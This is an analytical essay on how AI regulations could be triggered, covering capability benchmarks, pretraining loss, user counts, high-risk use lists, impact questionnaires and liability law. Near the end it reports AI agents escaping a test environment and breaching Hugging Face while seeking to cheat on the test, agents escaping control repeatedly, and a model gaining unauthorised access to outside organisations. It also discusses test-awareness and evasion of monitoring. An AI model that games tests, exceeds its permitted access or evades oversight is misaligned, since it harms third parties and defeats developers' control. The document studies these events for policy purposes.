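A law that compares models with one another doesn't need a fixed score. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a model as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best, so the threshold is in effect the best performance from a year earlier, and it changes without anyone having to revise it.

When progress is fast, a line based on year-old records covers a very wide range of ability. In March 2027, the record from a year earlier on ARC-AGI-3 will be under 1%, so by that test alone, a model that solved 2% of it would count as frontier alongside one that solved everything. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* reduces this problem by referring to a wide range of benchmarks. The paper also recommends a basic level of outside audit for frontier AI in general and, as a near-term goal, a stricter level for the companies closest to the state of the art. The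 stricter level gives auditors more access to non-public information and relies less on what the company tells them.

Unreleased models should also count among the best, because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it. In November 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Outsiders normally can't see such scores, so they can't tell how capable the best models are.

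Like a relative compute threshold, a relative capability threshold exempts a model once other models overtake it, even if it can still do something dangerous. Companies' safety frameworks avoid this by defining their triggers by the dangerous ability itself.

### Tests for a dangerous ability

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without safeguards. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note that the promise let companies define these thresholds by capability, estimated risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. In practice, the best-known frameworks rely heavily on capability.

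Anthropic's framework has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known kind of weapon. The higher one concerns novel weapons. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it with sets of technical questions, has experts probe it, and sometimes compares how people perform with and without its help. Staff then judge whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, the company must apply the matching safeguards. For the lower threshold, these include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

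Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold can be difficult even with all the test results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had reached the lower threshold, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

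This kind of trigger has a clear advantage over a general score because it matches the safeguard to the danger. A model that is very good at geometry but no help in a laboratory doesn't need a filter for questions about toxins. The drawback is that the threshold is a written description, and a company has to decide whether its own product fits it. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety for uncertain estimates, and they prefer an imperfect threshold now to a perfect one later. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 follows the same logic. A margin leads to more false alarms, which do harm here because filters sometimes block legitimate biologists.

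### Pretraining loss

Benchmarks and danger tests cover only the abilities that evaluators have thought of. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued for a measure without that limitation.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that reads "I really like" and has to predict "chocolate". To calculate pretraining loss, researchers look up the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results over a text:

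loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so loss and log-perplexity are the same number. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and its perplexity is 2. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

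OpenAI measured its models' loss on a sample of its own source code that it had kept out of training. In *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, the journalist Cornelißen (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to OpenAI, the large advances in mathematics and computer security came with models that scored below 0.8. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732.

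Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would have to stop when a model's loss fell below a set value, and could continue only once people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. The milestone might be a successor to today's practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. The industry would then set the next limit.

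Cornelißen favours loss over benchmarks because models master each new benchmark quickly, while loss has remained the same measure for years and has fallen before new abilities appeared. He cites the solutions to long-open mathematical problems that began to appear one after another in a single chat thread soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027. Loss can also be determined early, since a developer can measure it before the reinforcement learning stage and forecast it even sooner.

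He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones, and perhaps nobody is testing for them. That is a good reason to watch a general measure but a poor basis for choosing where to put the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. OpenAI employees said soon afterwards that Pachocki wasn't making a specific proposal, and he did not set a figure for the first limit.

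### How fast loss is falling

If loss is falling quickly, developers have little time to agree on a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. OpenAI would get from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the old one.

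The change may not mean that research in general has sped up sevenfold. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

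The capability indices add to the doubt, because ECI scores have not accelerated nearly as much as improvements in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR has since proposed, which is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a benchmark may let it write pages of reasoning before it answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until the question is settled, a regulator can't tell how large a gain in ability a given fall in loss represents.

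### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own. He called loss an excellent research tool but identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. As evidence, he cited models with nearly the same loss but very different scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

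| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also compares GPT-4o with o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

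These examples may overstate the problem somewhat, because the step from GPT-4o to o3 includes the introduction of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Post-training may not produce another gain that large. But the 2026 figures in 机器之心's report are irregular too. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.002 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, yet the index rose by nearly the same amount each time, 4.7 points and then 4.8.

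Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the gap for models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as among the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result would hold for them, particularly if a cap led them to put all their effort into post-training.

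Loss sets a floor under a model's ability but no ceiling, as Kaplan says in a passage quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A model whose loss falls below a set limit is very probably capable, but one whose loss stays above it may be just as capable. A loss trigger used alone would therefore err mainly by missing capable models.

### Comparing laboratories and manipulating the measure

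A shared limit also requires companies to measure loss the same way. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,700, the first model's loss per token is 0.90 and the second's is 0.69. The second model then appears to have reached the range in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities.

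Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. The companies would also have to use the same text, since source code is easier to predict than a novel. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a third party could fairly easily put together a common dataset. Its assessment of Pachocki's idea, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), treats manipulation as a much bigger concern. It describes a hypothetical model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite, because it gives a probability of zero to tokens that do occur and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

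An auditor would notice that trick at once. Subtler changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens together or changing how the software splits text, are harder to judge because a developer may have honest reasons for them. Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could worsen its loss without weakening the finished product that customers buy, so it would have little to lose. To get a low score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. I expect outside auditors would catch the lie more easily than an odd choice of training method.

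A third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be less safe, because a badly designed reward teaches a model to chase scores, and such a flaw could occur in any of the thousands of reinforcement learning tasks Anthropic uses. He compared four Claude models that went through post-training together. In automated audits for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. Models increasingly suspect when they are being tested, which weakens any trigger that depends on a test.

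OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. Neither company's evidence settles which danger is greater.

Larsen and colleagues share most of Kaplan's objections to the loss limit but view it more favourably. They add that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, so a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could advance very quickly. They also find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Even so, they would welcome the limit if a reasonable third party administered it, because it would provide some extra time and companies could add further restrictions later. They rank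 it below other ways of slowing AI development.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. This is the better design for a trigger. Loss is available early but misses a lot, so developers can use it to decide when to prepare the later tests, and the results of those tests can determine which safeguards apply.

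### Does a capability score predict harm?

Raman and colleagues stress that even a perfect measure of capability would be an imperfect proxy for risk. They object that company frameworks concentrate on catastrophic misuse and neglect slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination, and the damage small specialised tools can do. For example, a hospital model that sorts patients badly would show no dangerous capability in weapons tests and would score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3.

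Capability scores can also be a poor guide to the misuse they are meant to predict. Models from 2025 did well on written biology tests, which raised the fear that they would help beginners with dangerous laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a real laboratory either with mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of tasks that together imitated producing a virus from genetic material.

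In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

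The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, whatever the models' test scores suggested. It is weak evidence that the models gave no help, because those percentages correspond to only four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a standard 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have nearly tripled the success rate. Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4, a model of the same generation, may have been unnecessary as far as novices are concerned, but nobody could have known that in May 2025, and the trial doesn't prove it.

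The result shows very little about later models. o3, one of the leading models in spring 2025, scores 149 on Anthropic's index, while Fable 5.2 scores 179.4. Newer models may be better at explaining a failed experiment, and people have had more practice using them. The trial also didn't examine trained biologists, who can already do the bench work and might need help only with planning.

Repeating the trial for every new model would answer these questions, but it would be slow. Hong and colleagues ran their trial between June and August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. If a regulator had waited for those results before requiring safeguards, developers would already have replaced the models it was ruling on.

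## How can an obligation be triggered by expected impact?

An obligation based on expected impact depends on how a model will be used, whether for writing birthday poems or triaging patients. Training compute and test scores don't show this, so whoever applies the rule has to find it out or estimate it before assigning duties. Legislators and companies have tried counting users, listing sensitive settings, scoring each system with a questionnaire, and estimating the harm itself.

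### Counting users

The European Union's Digital Services Act, the 2022 law on online platforms, puts extra duties on any platform or search engine with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Unlike 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, this number has a stated basis of about a tenth of the EU's population, and the European Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. Companies publish their user numbers every six months. Once the Commission designates a service, the company has four months before it must assess and reduce the risks the service creates for society and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Commission lifts the designation if the number of users stays below 45 million for a full year.

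A company and a regulator can disagree about who counts as a user. The online shop Zalando sells both its own goods and those of other sellers, but only the sales by other sellers make it a platform. Zalando put its relevant users at about 30 million, while the Commission counted all 83 million people who used the site. In 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission, because Zalando couldn't show which of them had seen only its own goods. User numbers can also change quickly. OpenAI reported about 41 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 2025, and about 120 million for the next six months.

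User numbers matter less in the AI Act. The Commission may decide that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data and compute, its benchmark results and autonomy, its reach in the European market, and its number of registered end users. Under the item on reach, a model is presumed to have high impact once it has 10,000 business users. This is a low figure, about one in 3,000 of the EU's more than 30 million businesses. But reaching it does not by itself create new duties, because the Commission still has to decide whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

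A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can prompt that decision by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". The panel may do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, and it must give its reasons. Bommasani and colleagues see the panel as a way to catch models that the numerical thresholds miss. The experts could, for example, send an alert about a small model that is unusually popular with teenagers. Alerts are harder for a developer to predict than a compute threshold, because it can calculate its FLOP in advance but not when the panel will become concerned.

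### Listing sensitive settings

User counts are a poor measure of vulnerability, which the AI Act's list of high-risk uses reflects better. The list, in Annex III, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including patient triage and credit scoring), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A separate rule covers AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

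With a list, lawmakers assess the impact once for a whole category of uses. Before the Commission adds a use, it must consider how many people the system could harm and how badly, whether they can avoid depending on the result, whether age or poverty makes them vulnerable, and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. A company then only has to check whether its product is on the list. It can do this while still designing the product, much earlier than it could check a user count.

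The duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to start in August 2026 but have been deferred to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. The developer makes this judgement itself and has to document it. Systems that profile people don't qualify for the exemption.

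Lists of high-risk uses also fit general-purpose models badly. In a history of AI definitions for the policy group Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues relay the example of a teacher who uses an ordinary chatbot to grade pupils. Grading is a listed use, so by changing the chatbot's purpose, the teacher or the school may have become the provider of a high-risk system, with risk management and documentation duties that any school would find hard to meet. Putting the duties on the chatbot's developer is hardly better, since the developer can't foresee every use of its model.

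South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, combines a list of fields with a compute threshold. "High-impact" AI means systems that are used in a listed field, such as drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, hiring, lending or the assessment of schoolchildren, and that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company offering such a system must plan for its risks, be able to explain its results, protect users and arrange human supervision. Separate safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, whatever their use. A hiring tool built on a model that meets this threshold could therefore fall under both sets of duties, while a small triage model would fall only under the first. Companies must check for themselves whether their AI is high-impact, but they can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer,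 which is useful in borderline cases.

### Scoring each system

Canada's government scores the systems it uses to make or support decisions about the public, whereas a list treats every system in a category alike. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the design stage and again before launch, and publish the result.

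The first part of the questionnaire covers risk, including whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable, how long the effects of a decision last, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether the algorithm is a trade secret. The points for these answers add up to the raw impact score. The second part covers mitigation, including whether the department has consulted outsiders, tested its data for bias, kept an audit trail and given people a way to appeal. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score, as a share of the maximum raw score, determines the impact level.

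| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Outside expert review | Who may decide | Approval needed to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | up to 25% | none | the system alone | no special approval |
| II | 26–50% | at least one kind | the system alone | no special approval |
| III | 51–75% | at least one kind | a person makes the final decision | head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | at least two kinds | a person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

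Suppose a government department uses a system to rule on claims for disability benefit, and the maximum scores are 200 for risk and 80 for mitigation (the actual maximums change when the government revises the questionnaire). The claimants are vulnerable, and a wrong refusal can leave someone without income for months, so the department's answers give a raw risk score of 112, or 56%, which is Level III. The department scores 66 for mitigation, or 82.5%, because it has consulted disability groups and set up an appeals process. Since this is above the 80% mark, it deducts 15% from the raw score. That leaves about 95 points, or 48%, which puts the system at Level II, where software may refuse a claim without any person looking at it. With a mitigation score of 62, just under the 80% mark, the system would have stayed at Level III, and an official would have had to make the final decision.

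This is odd, because the refusal is equally serious for the claimant in both cases. Consultation and documentation may make wrong refusals rarer, but they have also removed the safeguard most likely to catch one. This can only happen to systems slightly over the boundary, because a 15% deduction can't bring a raw score above about 59% down to Level II. Still, many of the answers call for judgement, and a department that would prefer not to pay for officials knows which answers would let it avoid doing so.

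The questionnaire distinguishes between two systems built on the same model, which no compute threshold can do. However, the directive doesn't cover private companies, and a department fills in the questionnaire for one defined service. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to fill it in for thousands of services it has never seen.

### Estimating the harm itself

California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes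 some risks, including those from information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The law covers developers based on compute and revenue, and this definition determines what they must write about and which events they must report. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no standard for the assessments and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. The definition also requires the harm to come from "a single incident". If a badly designed triage model contributed to one death in each of 60 hospitals, the total would exceed 50, but no single incident would come close. Bad triage also isn't among the listed kinds of incident.

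A company could go further and base its decisions on an estimate of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Suppose 200 criminal groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out a billion-dollar attack. The probability of at least one such attack in a year is 1 − 0.9999<sup>200</sup>, or about 2%. If a new model triples each group's chance, the probability rises to about 5.8%. A company with a limit of one extra percentage point couldn't release the model.

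But if there are only 20 such groups, the probability rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, and the same model passes easily. Nobody has a reliable count of such groups, and their chance of success is at least as hard to estimate. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions on the capability thresholds. In the example with 200 groups, the increase stays under one percentage point only if the model raises each group's chance of success by no more than about half. Evaluators can at least try to test that by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

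Even this test is demanding. The previous section's trial with novices gave a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so a trial of that size couldn't have shown whether a model was above or below a limit of 1.5. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators, not companies, should eventually decide how much risk is acceptable, and that risk thresholds should have more influence if the estimates improve.

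### The case for looking at use

Governor Newsom made the best-known political argument for impact-based triggers when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to take safety precautions, such as being able to shut a model down. Newsom objected that it ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, but none to small specialised models, which he thought might prove just as dangerous. He argued that this could make the public feel safer than it was.

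Newsom's complaint about false alarms, which the verse-writing model also illustrates, has a point. It is weaker against SB 1047 because the bill targeted mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure, where the danger comes from what a model can do for anyone with access to it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold and no list of high-risk settings. He accepted a criteria-based trigger once its duties were mostly about disclosure.

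*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues instead that lawmakers should regulate the use of AI, not its development. It was written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would profit from rules that exempt them. The paper gives good evidence against cost thresholds. Developers build on one another's models, so it is unclear whose spending counts. The final training run of one small DeepSeek model probably cost less than $1,000, but the research and earlier models behind it cost closer to $1 billion. A $100 million threshold would cover or exempt that model depending on which of these costs are counted.

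Appenzeller and Perault propose using revenue instead, which they describe as a measure of how people use AI. Revenue measures the size of the company, which suits a rule meant to spare start-ups, but an advertising firm and a hospital supplier with equal sales can do very different amounts of harm. The level of the threshold also matters a great deal. A Texas proposal they mention set it at $100 billion, which would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic when they wrote, though they think it would still separate large companies from small ones.

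### Information that arrives late

A model's impact is usually observed too late to influence its training or testing. Lists and questionnaires avoid this delay because they base expected impact on the intended use, but people also use models in unintended ways, as the example of the teacher with the chatbot shows.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers often lack information about downstream impact even after release, especially for open models, which run on other people's machines. The developer of a closed model can count requests to its servers, but it won't learn that a nurse overlooked a patient because of the model's answer. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments may need other ways to monitor the market, such as a reporting system in which developers must report harmful events and users may do so. Regulators could then learn of harms that nobody had thought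 to list. Such systems depend on people reporting, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

### Companies that classify themselves

Most of these triggers rely on the regulated organisation to say whether it meets them. New York City has taken this approach to hiring software with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law applies to employers that use an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The trigger is impact-based because it depends on how much the software influences someone's job prospects. The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool counts only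 if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses the score to overrule other evidence.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

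These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some don't use such software. Others may use it but have concluded that a recruiter's judgement counts for more than the score, which exempts them, and they don't have to disclose this. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It is worse for a regulator than a low compliance rate, because the regulator can't tell which employers to investigate first.

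Discretion may also have skewed the published audit results. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio is 0.8, which American employment lawyers use as a rough threshold for suspecting discrimination. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. When New York State's comptroller later examined the city's enforcement, state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where city officials had found only one problem.

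The study covers one city, one kind of software and the law's first months, and the penalties were small. But the AI Act's exemption for low-risk systems and Korea's high-impact category also start with a company's judgement of its own product. The AI Act at least requires the company to keep a written record that an authority can demand. A compute threshold leaves less room for such judgement, although there are disputes about what compute to count.

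### A breach before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, a highly capable research model that existed only inside the company was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on the test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). According to California's legal complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face got in touch (reported by Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the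 Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

Real organisations suffered harm, so an impact-based trigger should have had something to detect. Most of the existing ones did not apply.

| Trigger | Did it apply to the breach? |
|---|---|
| 45 million users (Digital Services Act) | No. The research model was neither a platform nor a search engine. |
| 10,000 business users (AI Act, Annex XIII) | No. The research model had no outside customers. |
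| High-risk list (AI Act, Annex III) | No. Testing a model's hacking ability isn't a listed use, and the duties haven't started. |
| Critical safety incident (SB 53) | No, according to the state. |
| Serious incident (AI Act) | Disputed. |

No user-count threshold could have captured this harm, because very few people could use the research model, yet it could reach an enormous number once its containment failed. User counts measure exposure well only when the harm comes from people using the model.

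SB 53 doesn't count users, but it failed as well, because California officials said the breach didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, Pho reports. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, says reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP line, as an earlier section described. Both explanations can be true, in which case lowering the compute threshold would not have been enough. State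 senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. But that bill had the same compute line, so it would also have missed any model below it.

One duty in SB 53 applies before a model is released. Large developers must regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and violations of the law can carry penalties of up to $1 million each, according to the law firm O'Melveny. This duty is impact-based, and it applies even if a model has no outside users and has harmed no one. However, it covers only models above the compute threshold, and developers estimate the risk themselves.

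The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it is unclear whether that covers the breach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Lenhart and colleagues reproduce, excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. The Act also exempts testing before release, unless it takes place in real-world conditions, and a test that accidentally escapes onto the internet does not clearly fit either category. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that similar ones in future may fall outside the Act. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

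Although lawyers still disagree, the Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI for information about the breach, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. Citing that report, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. OpenAI also filed no formal report on a separate incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

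California has meanwhile used older law to sue OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition, allegedly by misleading the public about its testing. Neither claim depends on compute, test scores or user numbers. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that it has published its findings and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI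 lab".

General liability law can cover harms that no legislator listed, but a court decides what the company should have done only after the harm occurs. The penalties alone may also be too small to change how companies behave. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation, so 80 incidents counted as one violation each would total $200,000. A court could count many more violations, for example one for each misled customer. The state also wants an injunction and the surrender of profits, which could cost OpenAI far more.

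A duty that prevents this kind of breach has to begin while the model is still in development. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI asked California in August to require stronger security and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes the suspicion that such rules would burden smaller competitors most. By then the company had already applied its own trigger, a capability threshold. It had announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability, and had paused some internal work on the model until better security was in place. This happened before Astra had any customers.

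## How do weather services decide on an impact-based warning?

Weather services now estimate harm in advance every day, a practice that is new to most AI regulators. For a long time, weather services relied on fixed thresholds for wind or rain instead.

### Why fixed thresholds fell out of favour

Forecasters can follow their procedure exactly and still issue a warning too late to be useful. In October 2013, Tropical Cyclone Fitow brought Shanghai 156 mm of rain in 18 hours, the most over such a period since 1961. According to Fleming and colleagues, the city's forecasters raised the alert level step by step, as their procedure required, and their warnings reached more than 18 million people. They issued the orange alert at 5:36 a.m. and the red alert, the highest, at 7:38, when rush hour was well under way on the first day of work and school after a national holiday. Ninety-seven roads flooded,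 people stuck in traffic could reach neither their offices nor their homes, and the public wanted to know why the warnings had come so late.

The service issued the red alert only once the rain had passed the red threshold, which took no account of the time of day. A forecaster who considered how the rain would affect the morning commute would have had a reason to warn people before they left home. But the service could also have gained time without considering impact, by applying the same threshold to the forecast instead of waiting for the rain to pass it.

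Britain's Met Office set up its national warning service in 1988, after the Great Storm of October 1987. According to the Met Office's *National Severe Weather Warning Service* (2026), a guide for app developers, the service switched from basing warnings on weather thresholds to basing them on impact after the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, a law on preparing for emergencies. The Met Office consulted emergency responders and the public before making the change, which Netweather, a British forecasting website, dates to 2011.

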